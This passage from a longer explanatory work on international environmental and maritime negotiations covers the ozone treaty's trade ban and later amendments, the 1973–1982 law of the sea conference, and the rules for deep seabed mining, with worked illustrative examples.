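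Barrett (2009) explains in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* that members of the technology panel are closely involved with the affected industries, their regulators and the bodies that set technical standards. The people who must meet a new target have therefore often helped judge whether it is achievable. The process also encourages invention, because a company that develops a good substitute can expect the parties to restrict the older chemical, which creates a market for the new one. Experts may favour their own employers' products, but a panel without industry members would know much less about what factories could do.

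### Barrett's tipping point

Barrett's theory, set out most fully in his book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), is that the trade ban worked because it hurt outsiders more as more states joined. A ban by a few small countries barely hurts an outsider, but a ban by nearly every country can hurt it more than complying would.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose there are 100 equal states, and joining costs each one 5 units, after counting the benefit it gets from its own restraint. Parties and non-parties cannot trade with each other, and a state loses 0.1 for each state it cannot trade with. If *k* other states have joined, the costs to the next state are:

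- joining: 5 + 0.1 × (99 − *k*)
- staying out: 0.1 × *k*

The state also benefits from the restraint of the *k* parties whichever option it chooses, so that benefit does not affect its choice.

| Other states in the treaty | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.9 | 0 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 5.0 |
| 74 | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| 75 | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| 99 | 5.0 | 9.9 |

A state gains from joining the treaty only if at least 75 others have joined. If fewer have, members leave until none remain. Once enough states are in, the rest join too. Both outcomes are stable because no state gains by changing its choice alone.

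The other parts of the protocol make the tipping point easier to reach. If a fund paid 4 of the 5 units for every state, joining would be worthwhile once 55 others had joined. In reality someone has to finance the fund, but paying only some states would still help. An entry-into-force clause with a threshold of 76 ratifications would also help, because the treaty would bind no state until each party had at least 75 partners.

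The penalty has to be large enough, however. If a state lost only 0.05 for each trading partner cut off, even the last outsider would lose just 4.95 by staying out, which is less than the 5 it would lose by joining. Parties must also be willing to carry out the ban, and in the example each party loses 2.5 by doing so when 75 states are inside and 25 outside. Barrett argues that the threat was credible for ozone because the parties had their own reason to carry it out. Without a ban, factories in non-party countries could have taken over the business that the parties' companies had given up, a problem he calls leakage.

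By his account, the parties never had to use the ban against anyone, because the threat was enough. The theory predicts this outcome, but the outcome also makes the theory hard to test, because nobody can observe which states would have stayed out without the threat. The Fund, public concern and ever cheaper substitutes also encouraged states to join and remain.

### Why Kyoto went differently

Barrett contrasts the ozone treaty with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases. He says a treaty of this kind must attract broad participation, secure compliance, and require large changes in behaviour. A treaty can easily achieve one or two of these by giving up another.

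The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut emissions by about 5 per cent on average between 2008 and 2012, but set no limits for developing countries. Russia and several of its neighbours received allowances well above what they were emitting after their economies collapsed, so they could join at no cost and sell the surplus. The United States refused to ratify. Canada ratified, but in 2005 its emissions were 30 per cent above its target.

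The Kyoto Protocol's penalty for exceeding an emissions limit was weak. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much would have to make 130 tonnes of additional cuts in the next period, but it could demand a generous new limit before agreeing to that period, or leave the treaty, as Canada did in 2011. Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone, by contrast, the controls are permanent and cover both production and consumption, and developing countries have to reach the same end point with financial help. Other countries apply the trade penalty, so it does not depend on the offender's cooperation.

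Adding a trade ban to Kyoto would not have solved the problem. Customs officers can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but they can't tell from a product how much carbon dioxide its manufacture emitted. Making almost anything emits carbon dioxide, and two identical products may have caused very different emissions because one factory used coal power and the other hydropower. Barrett also doubts that a threat to ban most trade would be credible, and thinks it might start a trade war.

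He concedes that the conditions for agreement on ozone were "unusually favourable". Ozone loss harmed every country, substitutes were fairly cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were well placed to make their replacements. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that carrying out the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion, in 1985 dollars. It put the benefits to the country at $3,575 billion if other states took part, and at $1,373 billion if the United States acted alone. Most of the benefit came from avoided deaths from skin cancer, so the totals depend heavily on long-range forecasts and on the value placed on a life. But the benefits would have exceeded the cost in both cases even if they had been a tenth of the estimate.

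By those estimates, the United States was never in a prisoners' dilemma, because its own restraint would bring it benefits worth about 65 times the cost. The largest consumer therefore had reason to act without the trade ban or the Fund. Those were needed to bring in countries with less to gain and to stop production from moving abroad. Climate change is much closer to a prisoners' dilemma, so a climate treaty would have to do much more.

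### Illegal CFC-11

The protocol has no international inspectors. Each party reports its own production and trade to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. Parties had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2010, when developing countries had to stop making it.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, published in *Nature*, that the amount of CFC-11 in the air had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before. CFC-11 breaks down at a known, slow rate, so the most likely explanation was a rise in emissions, which the team calculated at about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators could hardly explain so large an increase. The growing difference in CFC-11 levels between the northern and southern hemispheres pointed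 to a source in the north, and other evidence pointed to eastern Asia.

In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma had recorded short spikes of the chemical, and the researchers used weather models to work out where the air had come from. They found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. They could not locate the rest, partly because much of the world has no station close enough to detect such emissions.

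The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam manufacturers, and several said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government inspected companies, shut down illegal plants and prosecuted offenders. In 2021 Montzka and colleagues reported that global CFC-11 emissions had fallen by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their 2008–2012 level.

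Public evidence from the atmosphere was enough to make a powerful government enforce its own law, without the parties imposing trade sanctions. It may have helped that China had accepted Fund money to end this use of CFC-11. But the extra emissions had continued for more than five years before scientists published the finding. That delay was tolerable for ozone because a few years of cheating could not undo the whole agreement.

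### The Kigali Amendment

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced many CFCs and HCFCs because they contain no chlorine and do not directly destroy ozone as those chemicals do. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and by 2016 their use was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. After seven years of talks, the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016 to reduce them under the ozone protocol. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) justifies this legally on the grounds that the Vienna Convention covers human activities that harm the ozone layer, and that climate change also affects that layer.

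Industrialised countries began their cuts in 2019 and must reach 85 per cent by 2036. Most developing countries accepted limits from 2024 and must reach an 80 per cent cut by 2045. A smaller group that includes India and several hot countries must begin by 2028 and reach 85 per cent by 2047. The Secretariat's projections suggest the amendment will avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100.

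World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and the Secretariat says almost all parties have met their initial targets. By 18 November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The 22 others include Algeria, Iran, Iraq, Qatar and Ukraine. A ban on trading HFCs with states that have not ratified begins in 2033. Because China, India, the United States and the European Union have all ratified, a country that depends on imported refrigerants will have few suppliers if it does not.

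### The position in late 2026

The size of the ozone hole varies with the weather, so a single year is a poor measure of recovery. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), found that the 2025 hole was one of the least severe in over two decades. In 2026, an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind around Antarctica, helped make the hole the seventh-largest in 48 years by average area. Its peak area was 27.1 million square kilometres. A NASA scientist involved in the measurements estimated that the peak could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air still contained as many ozone-depleting chemicals as it did in 2000. NOAA (2026) still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century.

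A more lasting problem is that the treaty's production limits exempt feedstocks, the chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. Governments expected feedstock use to decline and only about 0.5 per cent of the material to escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock use instead rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. Reimann and colleagues (2026) now put typical losses at 3.6 per cent of production, about seven times the earlier assumption. If that continues, they estimate that ozone recovery over the middle latitudes could come 7 years later, with a range of 6 to 11. In the scenarios described by MIT, the return to 1980 conditions moves from 2066 to 2073. Other models give different recovery dates, so the length of the delay is more useful than either year.

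The parties know about the problem but have been slow to act. At their November 2025 meeting they postponed a decision on feedstocks, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). Stricter rules would affect factories that produce plastics, refrigerants and other chemicals, and banning the feedstocks would be much more disruptive than banning a spray-can propellant.

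The November 2026 meeting in Kigali dealt mainly with funding. The Ozone Secretariat records that the parties gave the Multilateral Fund $695 million for 2027–2029, of which only $360 million was new and the rest was unspent money from earlier years. The technology panel had estimated a need of between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to an earlier report by allAfrica. The Secretariat says the package is adequate, but it covers at most 57 per cent of the panel's estimate. The Secretariat also warned, in a report on its July meeting, that its own cash could fall below the required reserve by 2031 if only three-quarters of contributions arrived.

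Detection may also get harder. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that WMO warned in September that the network of ground stations tracking the ozone layer is shrinking. The parties in Kigali discussed adding stations to monitor controlled chemicals, especially in the Global South, but could not agree on operating arrangements for the host countries. As happened with CFC-11, measurements of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making HCFC-22, do not match the emissions that countries report. The parties asked their science panel for more analysis and encouraged governments to share atmospheric data voluntarily.

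## The law of the sea conference, 1967 to 1982: one bargain for every use of the ocean

The states that rewrote the law of the sea between 1973 and 1982 tried to settle the rules for every use of the ocean in a single treaty, whereas the ozone treaties covered a short list of chemicals.

The old law was simple. From the seventeenth century, a coastal state controlled only a narrow belt of water, its territorial sea, and everything beyond was open to all. Many states set the belt at three miles, which some scholars trace to the range of an eighteenth-century cannon. (A mile at sea is a nautical mile, about 1.85 kilometres.)

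### Why the narrow limit failed

The United States made the first big break with this rule. In 1945 President Truman, partly under pressure from oil companies, claimed all the natural resources of the continental shelf, the shallow seabed that extends from the coast. Production from American offshore wells rose from about 25 million barrels of oil in 1947 to 240 million in 1965. Other governments also made claims, including Chile, Peru and Ecuador, which had claimed 200 miles of sea by 1950, mainly to keep foreign fishing fleets out.

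Koh (1983), in *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea*, describes how those fleets came to include factory ships with electronic tracking gear, which could stay at sea for months, far from home, and fish an area until some species ran low. The coastal state had the strongest reason to conserve the fish, but under the old rule it could do little beyond three miles from shore. A state that respected the rule left the fish off its coast to others, so each state that claimed more sea gave its neighbours a reason to do the same. Supertankers leaking oil along crowded coasts added to the pressure. In 1970 Canada claimed the right to regulate ships up to 100 miles from its shores to protect Arctic waters from pollution.

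Two earlier conferences had failed to stop the spread of claims. The first, in Geneva in 1958, produced four conventions but no agreed width for the territorial sea. The second, in 1960, dealt only with that width and with fishing limits, and its main proposal fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed. According to the United Nations (1998), by the time the third conference opened, only 25 states still claimed a three-mile territorial sea, while 66 claimed 12 miles, 15 claimed between 4 and 10, and 8 claimed 200.

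### Pardo's speech

On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, asked the General Assembly to consider international control of the deep seabed. His speech, printed in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), is best known for its account of manganese nodules, potato-shaped lumps of metal-rich rock on the ocean floor. Using estimates by the mining engineer John Mero, Pardo said that the nodules of the Pacific held enough cobalt for 200,000 years at 1960 rates of use. He put the cost of mining, shipping and processing them at about $28.50 a ton and the value of the metal at $40 to $100. He said that commercial exploitation was imminent, but it had not begun when the conference ended fifteen years later.

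He also warned of an arms race on the seabed. Submarines carrying nuclear missiles helped keep the peace because they were hard to find, so an enemy could not destroy a country's power to retaliate. Tracking devices on the ocean floor might make them easier to find. A state that put military equipment there would want to protect it, and would probably claim the waters around it.

Under existing law, a state could acquire unowned land by occupying it, and the more remote the land, the less control the state had to show. Pardo feared that governments with the right technology would divide up the seabed in this way. An American congressman had already asked "why the rush?", arguing that new legal barriers would deter investment before anyone could mine the seabed. Pardo replied that governments should consider the question "before events take an irreversible course".

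In December 1970 the General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the common heritage of mankind, meaning that it belongs to no state and that all should share its benefits. The United States and the Soviet Union had separately proposed a conference early in 1967 on the width of the territorial sea, passage through straits and fishing. Beesley (1983), Canada's ambassador to the talks, recalls in *The Negotiating Strategy of UNCLOS III* that the major powers wanted to keep the agenda to a "manageable package". Canada sided with Norway and the developing countries, which thought that no issue could be settled unless all of them were. The Assembly agreed and called a conference to deal with all the issues together.

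### How 160 states wrote one text

The conference held eleven sessions between December 1973 and September 1982. About 160 states took part, and they began without a draft treaty. Their agenda had 25 items.

The delegates first agreed on how to make decisions. Under a "Gentlemen's Agreement" of November 1973, the conference could not vote on a matter of substance until it had formally decided that all efforts to agree were exhausted. Tommy Koh, the Singaporean ambassador who was the conference's president for its last two years, lists the other steps in *The Negotiating Process of UNCLOS III*: a cooling-off period, another attempt at agreement led by the president, and two days' notice of any vote. The rule reflected the balance of power between coastal and landlocked states, which each had more than a third of the votes, enough to block a text. Beesley says the two groups used to count their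 numbers aloud to remind each other of this.

Consensus also applied to the treaty as a whole. In this package deal, agreement on any point was provisional until the rest was complete, and states would then have to accept or refuse the entire convention, with no reservations. The aim was to stop states from accepting only the parts they liked. Canada had done this with the four 1958 conventions, ratifying only the one on the continental shelf because it liked that one and hoped to change the others.

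The lack of a draft became a serious problem, so in 1975 the chairs of the three main committees each wrote one on their own responsibility. Treves, in *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, counts these "negotiating texts" among the conference's two most important procedural devices. They gave delegates a common starting point in place of dozens of rival proposals. They also gave the chairs great influence, because a delegation that disliked an article now had to win support for changing it. From 1977 the leading officers jointly revised a combined text.

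Treves's other device was the small group. Koh began talks on the finances of seabed mining with about 140 delegations, narrowed them to about 30 experts, and finished with four negotiators, one from the United States and three (from Argentina, Mauritius and Pakistan) for the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries. Full committees then reviewed what such groups had agreed, so the states left out could still object. Much of this work took place in private and left few records. Beesley regretted the lack of records but doubted that delegates would have reached agreement on the record.

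Interests often cut across the usual blocs. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together, with Britain, France and Japan, to protect shipping and research. Landlocked Western states joined landlocked developing ones. But the Group of 77 mostly stayed united on seabed mining, where the talks came closest to a simple contest between rich and poor.

### Straits in exchange for zones

By the late 1960s, most states favoured a 12-mile territorial sea. The naval powers resisted because it would reduce the open water in straits. If the states on both shores claim the full limit, the open water left at the narrowest point is the strait's width minus twice the limit.

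| Strait | Width in miles | Open water with 3-mile limits | Open water with 12-mile limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibraltar | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Bab el Mandeb | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Malacca | 20 | 14 | 0 |
| Hormuz | 21 | 15 | 0 |

A 12-mile limit would have closed the high-seas corridor in more than 100 straits. Foreign ships would have kept only "innocent passage", the right to cross a territorial sea without harming the peace, good order or security of the coastal state. A submarine in innocent passage has to surface and show its flag, and aircraft have no right to fly over. The United States and the Soviet Union would not accept this for their fleets. Spain, Indonesia and other states beside straits did not want to give foreign warships more freedom than innocent passage so close to their coasts.

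The compromise was a new right called transit passage. Ships and aircraft may cross an international strait without hindrance, and the naval powers read the text as allowing submarines to stay submerged. In return, ships and aircraft must keep moving, obey rules on safety and pollution, and not threaten force against the states bordering the strait. For every other purpose, the water is part of the coastal state's territorial sea.

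Coastal states obtained the 12-mile limit and an exclusive economic zone reaching 200 miles from shore. Within the zone, the coastal state has sovereign rights over fish, oil, gas and minerals, while other states keep the freedom to sail, fly over and lay cables. A 200-mile territorial sea would have given the coastal state control of both resources and traffic. Separating the two made the exchange possible, because most coastal states cared more about resources and the naval powers cared more about movement.

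The zones gave coastal states most of the ocean wealth that anyone could reach at the time. They cover some 38 million square nautical miles and, by the United Nations' estimate, hold about 87 per cent of known and estimated undersea oil and gas. Coastal states argued during the talks that 99 per cent of the world's fish catch also came from within 200 miles of shore. Beesley thought Pardo had wanted partly to restrain coastal states from extending their claims. They extended them anyway, and the common heritage that remained consisted largely of nodules.

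### Did the package help?

An invented example shows the case for linking issues. The numbers are each side's gain or loss.

| | Naval power | Coastal state |
|---|---|---|
| Transit passage through straits | +5 | −2 |
| 200-mile economic zones | −3 | +4 |
| Both together | +2 | +2 |
| Seabed mining rules | −3 | +3 |
| All three together | −1 | +5 |

Taken separately, each of the first two rules has a loser who will block it, but both sides gain from accepting the two together. Adding the mining rules spoils the bargain, because the naval power now does better by refusing the whole treaty. (In reality the superpowers had long coastlines and gained from the zones as well, so their interests were less opposed than the table suggests.)

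Koh names the long agenda and the decision to write one convention as two reasons why the talks took so long. James Sebenius, a negotiation scholar who took part in the talks, wrote in 1991 that four features "virtually guaranteed" their length: near-universal participation, consensus, a comprehensive agenda and the package deal. The blog post *Sebenius on climate change* (2011), which quotes this passage, adds that a package forces its supporters to overcome all their opponents at once. But Sebenius did not oppose linking issues as such. According to the bookseller Schweitzer Online, his 1984 book offers ways to predict how adding or dropping issues and parties affects the chance of agreement.

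The political scientist Ernst Haas called the law of the sea a case of "premature" packaging, with issues "united only by the fact that they are situated on or under the water". *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011), by the same blogger, rejects this. Haas's description is wrong for straits and territorial seas, at least, since a 12-mile limit on territorial seas changes the law of every narrow strait. It fits better for mining five kilometres down in mid-ocean, which has little to do with straits or territorial seas.

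The timing also suggests that the full package was too large. By the end of the 1974 session in Caracas, delegates had all but formally agreed on 12-mile territorial seas and 200-mile zones, provided that they could settle other issues, including straits. That September, *The Department of State Bulletin* (1974) printed the United States' own draft articles on an economic zone. The treaty took eight more years. Some governments didn't wait for it, and in 1976 the US Congress created a 200-mile fishing zone by ordinary law. The delay also affected the quality of the text. Delegates were reluctant to close any part before seeing the whole, so Beesley's drafting committee had to wait for years and then make more than 6,000 corrections in a hurry.

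A smaller treaty might not have passed. Landlocked states gained little from the coastal zones, and many developing countries regarded shared seabed wealth as their main reason to take part. They had the votes to block a treaty that served only naval powers and states with long coastlines. Trading passage through straits for coastal zones probably did require a package deal. It is much less certain that the package had to include seabed mining, which caused serious problems for the treaty.

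### The vote of 1982

Delegates expected to finish in 1981. According to Multinational Monitor's *Law of the Sea* (1981), the new Reagan administration announced a week before the March session that it would not conclude the talks until it had reviewed the whole draft, and a few days later it dismissed its acting chief negotiator, George Aldrich. The briefing paper in the CIA's *National Security Council (NSC) Meeting* listed two options for Reagan's advisers, to seek changes or to withdraw. Reagan chose the first. In January 1982 he said that the parts of the draft unrelated to seabed mining were acceptable, according to a government paper held by the Reagan Library. A group of mostly smaller Western countries tried until the last hours of the session to resolve the remaining differences, but failed.

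On 30 April 1982 the United States asked for a recorded vote. The conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Koh found it "somewhat ironical" that the country that had most insisted on consensus had ended it.

Bremer (1982), writing for the State Department, names the United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela as the four opponents. The United States objected to the mining rules. Turkey and Venezuela disliked the rules on maritime boundaries, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Managing Oceans*, and Israel's vote is usually attributed to the standing the conference had given the Palestine Liberation Organization. Most of the abstentions came from the Soviet bloc and Western Europe. Reagan (1982) confirmed in July that the United States would not sign, and noted that the countries voting no or abstaining produced more than 60 per cent of world output. Koh told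 Multinational Monitor (1982) that "ideological conservatives" had defeated the pragmatic ones in Washington. Koh was not a neutral observer, but American officials had accepted nearly everything outside the mining section.

The convention entered into force on 16 November 1994, a year after Guyana became the 60th state to ratify it. Few industrialised countries joined until a separate agreement in July 1994 revised the mining rules.

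### American practice outside the treaty

The United States still has not joined the convention. President Clinton sent it to the Senate in 1994, but the Senate has never approved it. Even so, American governments treat most of it as customary law, rules that bind states because states generally follow them and believe the law requires it. In March 1983 President Reagan proclaimed a 200-mile economic zone and said that the United States would respect the convention's balance of interests on navigation and other traditional uses of the sea. David and Digeser, in *The United States and the Law of the Sea Treaty*, note that the Clinton administration chose to abide by the convention when it took effect. One American participant, speaking in UNCLOS Debate's *Strange Bedfellows*, said that the country eventually achieved all its negotiating aims, the last of them through the 1994 revision.

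The package deal was meant to prevent this kind of selection, but it failed because the rules on zones and passage need little enforcement once most states follow them. A state that wants free passage for its navy elsewhere has reason to grant it at home, and one that respects its neighbours' 200-mile zones can expect them to respect its own. Treves accordingly presumes that the convention reflects customary law except where it sets up institutions. Beesley had asked in 1983 how anyone could create an institution by custom. A state outside the treaty can have an economic zone but has no vote in the treaty's bodies.

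### Binding settlement of disputes

Unlike most treaties, the convention lets one party take another to a court or tribunal without the other's consent to the particular case. States can choose in advance among the International Court of Justice, a new tribunal for the law of the sea, and arbitration (Tzeng 2022, *Mediation and conciliation*). They can also exclude some subjects from these procedures, including maritime boundaries and military activities.

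States that use those exclusions still have some obligations. Australia excluded boundary disputes in March 2002, two months before neighbouring Timor-Leste became independent. In 2016 Timor-Leste used a fallback procedure called compulsory conciliation. Australia had to take part, but the panel's findings would not bind it. Koh (2017), in *Maritime Boundary Conciliation between Timor-Leste and Australia*, counts the case as a success, and the two governments signed a boundary treaty in 2018.

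The South China Sea became a harder test when the Philippines began a case against China in 2013. China, which had also excluded boundary disputes, refused to take part. The arbitrators went ahead, reasoning that they did not need to draw a boundary to decide what the convention allows a state to claim. On 12 July 2016 they ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the sea, and that it had violated the Philippines' rights in the Philippine economic zone. China declared the award void and has not complied. The International Progress Organization's *Maritime Order in the Global Era* (2026) still lists confrontations there among the main challenges to the rule of law at sea.

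The convention has no equivalent of the ozone treaty's trade ban, so a state that wins a case depends on other governments to press the loser to comply. The United States has urged China to accept the award and sends warships through the disputed waters, but it cannot bring its own case because it has not joined the convention.

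## Deep seabed mining: rules for an industry that did not yet exist

The law of the sea convention lost American support over its mining rules, which are in Part XI. They apply to the Area, the treaty's name for the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, which makes up most of the ocean floor. The International Seabed Authority (2022), in its history of the talks, describes Part XI as the largest part of the convention and the most difficult to negotiate. Nobody had mined the deep seabed commercially when delegates wrote the rules, and nobody has since.

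### The common heritage and the Authority

The convention adopted the common heritage principle of 1970 in Article 136. All rights to the Area's minerals belong to mankind as a whole, and a new organisation, the International Seabed Authority, acts on its behalf. A company therefore needs a contract with the Authority as well as the backing of a government. The Authority must share the proceeds fairly, with particular regard to developing countries.

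Those countries had two worries, as Jaeckel (2016) explains. They lacked the money to develop mining technology, so they might never benefit from the minerals. Some also exported metals from mines on land and feared that seabed supplies would push prices down.

The Group of 77 first wanted the Authority to do all the mining, while industrialised states wanted it to do little more than issue licences. In 1976 Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, offered a compromise in which private companies would mine alongside an international company, and industrialised countries would help that company with money and technology. This became known as the parallel system, and the international company became the Enterprise, a branch of the Authority. Every party to the convention has a vote in the Authority's Assembly, and a Council of 36 members supervises mining.

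### How an application would have worked

Annex III of the convention sets out how a company could apply to mine the seabed. The company needed a state party to sponsor it and paid $500,000 to apply. It had to find an area large enough for two mines, divide it into two parts of equal estimated value, and hand over its survey data on both. The Authority then had 45 days to choose one part to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries, and the company could mine the other.

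Two children can divide a cake the same way: one cuts and the other chooses. If a company offered one site worth $100 million and another worth $60 million, it could expect to be left with the worse one, so it did best by making them equal. The Enterprise also received a surveyed site without paying for the survey. But the method relied on honest data, because a company that concealed its richest nodules could still end up with the better site.

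The company also had to promise to sell its mining technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy equally good technology on the open market. This duty lasted until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. If another firm owned the technology, the company had to get the same promise from that firm or not use the technology.

Before it could produce anything, the company needed one more permit. To protect mines on land, Part XI (also in the United Nations text) limited seabed nickel for up to 20 years after the first mine opened. The ceiling was the growth in world nickel use over the five years before mining began, plus 60 per cent of the growth after that. Suppose the world used 700,000 tonnes at the start and use grew by 3 per cent a year. In the first year of mining the ceiling would be:

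- growth over the five years: about 111,500 tonnes
- 60 per cent of the next year's growth (24,300 tonnes): about 14,600 tonnes
- total: about 126,100 tonnes

The convention reserved 38,000 tonnes of this for the Enterprise, which left room for only two other mines of the same size. A company with a contract and a finished ship might therefore still have had to wait to start mining.

### The MIT model and the mining fees

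Delegates also had to decide what a company would pay the Authority, although nobody knew what a mine would cost or earn. In 1978 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a cost model of a deep-sea mining venture. Delegates could use such a model to see how a proposed fee would affect a company's return.

Sebenius (1982), in *The computer as mediator*, examines four negotiations that used such models. He argues that a model that appears independent and credible can reveal gains for both sides. It can also help delegates leave an entrenched position, because it is easier to be convinced by a calculation than to concede to an opponent.

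Delaying payments could benefit both sides. Suppose a mining company can pay the Authority either $50 million at once or $10 million a year for ten years, starting in year six. If the company needs a 15 per cent return on its money, the later payments cost it only $25 million in today's terms. If the Authority discounts the future at 5 per cent, they are worth about $60 million to it. Both would therefore prefer the later payments.

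Under the final terms, a company would pay $1 million a year until production began, then choose between two ways of paying. The table assumes a mine in its early years that sells $300 million of metal a year and earns a quarter of its profit from mining and the rest from processing.

| Method | Year with $100m profit | Year with no profit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of sales | $15m | $15m |
| 2% of sales plus 35% of mining profit | $14.75m | $6m |

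Under the method based only on sales, the charge rose to 12 per cent after ten years. Under the mixed method, the rates rose once a company had recovered its investment, to 4 per cent of sales and between 40 and 70 per cent of its mining profit.

According to Braeuninger and Koenig (2000), Sebenius's 1984 book on the talks also considers how the parties differed in judging probabilities and in how much risk they would accept. A government that expected huge profits would gladly give up a fixed charge for a share of them, and a company that expected modest profits would agree. Disagreement about the size of the gains could therefore make the fees easier to settle. But the model could not predict metal prices twenty years ahead, or how well machines would work that nobody had run at full scale. Deferring most of the payments also left the Authority with very little if mining never began.

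### Forecasts of early mining

Like Arvid Pardo, the Maltese ambassador, many companies believed that mining was imminent. According to Broadus and Hoagland (1984), international companies and several governments had by then spent several hundred million dollars in a decade on finding and recovering nodules. The article *Investments in Deep Sea Mining* judged the technology feasible and expected metal markets to improve significantly in the mid-1980s, but called the industry's political future "dismal".

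The markets were the bigger disappointment. Metal prices fell in the early 1980s, and mines on land could meet demand more cheaply. The companies blamed Part XI for much of their difficulty, but it cannot have been the only obstacle. The Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 let American companies apply for licences from their own government, without the Enterprise or a nickel ceiling, but those companies didn't mine the seabed either. They may have worried that other countries would not respect an American licence. After the 1994 revision, Calfee again described deep-sea mining as "an imminent reality".

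### Reagan's objections and the reply

American support had weakened before Reagan took office. Nelson (2022), in *Howard Hughes and the Strange Legal History of the Ocean Floor*, dates the change to 1977, when the draft gave the Authority and the Enterprise central roles. The Comptroller General told Congress in *Impediments To U.S. Involvement In Deep Ocean Mining Can Be Overcome* that the mining industry strongly opposed many of the provisions.

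In his two statements of 1982, Reagan objected that the rules would deter mining, did not guarantee qualified companies access to sites, and would compel sales of private technology. The United States would have been among the largest contributors but would have had only one vote in a Council that could take many decisions by a two-thirds or three-quarters majority. About twenty years after mining began, three-quarters of the parties could have changed the whole system, and the changes would have bound the United States without the Senate's consent. Reagan also worried that the treaty would set a precedent for other international organisations and that national liberation movements might share in the proceeds.

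Developing countries replied that they had already made a major concession by letting private companies mine at all. In return, the Enterprise was to receive money and technology, as an American Secretary of State had proposed. A reserved site was worth little to an Enterprise without equipment. Perera's *Law of the Sea Convention* treats the technology clause as part of a wider campaign to change the terms on which poor countries obtained technology from rich ones. The United States had also voted for the General Assembly's 1970 declaration on the common heritage, which made it hard for the country to argue later that the minerals were free to whoever reached them first.

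The reply explained the history of the bargain well but did not answer Reagan's point about votes. A state that had the mining technology and would pay a large share of the costs had little reason to join an organisation that could overrule it on both matters, especially if its companies could operate under American law.

### The 1994 Agreement

The UN Secretary-General opened informal talks on Part XI in 1990. By then the Cold War was ending, many developing countries had lost faith in state-owned companies, and large-scale mining looked decades away. The convention was also approaching the 60 ratifications it needed to enter into force, but hardly any industrialised countries had ratified it. Without them, developing countries would have to pay for the Authority largely by themselves.

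Governments adopted the Implementation Agreement in July 1994, four months before the convention took effect. Where the two texts conflict, the Agreement prevails.

| Subject | 1982 convention | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The Enterprise | Parties lend or guarantee the money for its first mine | No duty to fund it; it must begin with joint ventures |
| Technology | Companies must sell to the Enterprise on request | No compulsory sale |
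| Production | Ceiling on nickel | No ceiling, but limits on subsidies |
| Payments | Rates fixed in the treaty | Rates to be set later, similar to those for mines on land |
| Council votes | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus, depending on the subject | If consensus fails, a majority in any of four groups of states can block |
| Later changes | Three-quarters of parties can change the system for all | This power removed |

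Major consumers of the metals, major investors in seabed mining and major exporters each form a voting group with four seats, and three members of a group, such as three large investors, can block a decision. The Agreement also reserves a Council seat for the United States. When the Assembly elected members in July 2026, Italy took its seat on the understanding that it would step down if the United States joined, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

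The Agreement kept the common heritage principle, the Authority and the reserved sites. Most industrialised countries then joined the convention. The United States signed the Agreement but has ratified neither it nor the convention, although the Agreement dealt with most of Reagan's objections.

### The unfinished mining code

The Authority adopted rules on exploring for nodules in 2000, and for two other kinds of deposit in 2010 and 2012. By July 2026 it had issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors (Center for Biological Diversity, *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium*, 2026). It has not authorised any commercial mining (Research Institute for Sustainability, *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?*, 2026) because the Council has not finished the rules for it.

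In 2021 Nauru, a small Pacific state that sponsors a contractor, used a clause in the 1994 Agreement to give the Council two years to complete these rules. The Council missed the 2023 deadline. *New deep sea mining rules lack consensus despite US pressure* (Bottollier-Depois, 2025) reported that the Council finished a line-by-line reading of 107 draft regulations in July 2025 but was still far from agreement. A year later it was working on a third revised text. By then 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a precautionary pause, mainly because so little is known about life on the deep seabed.

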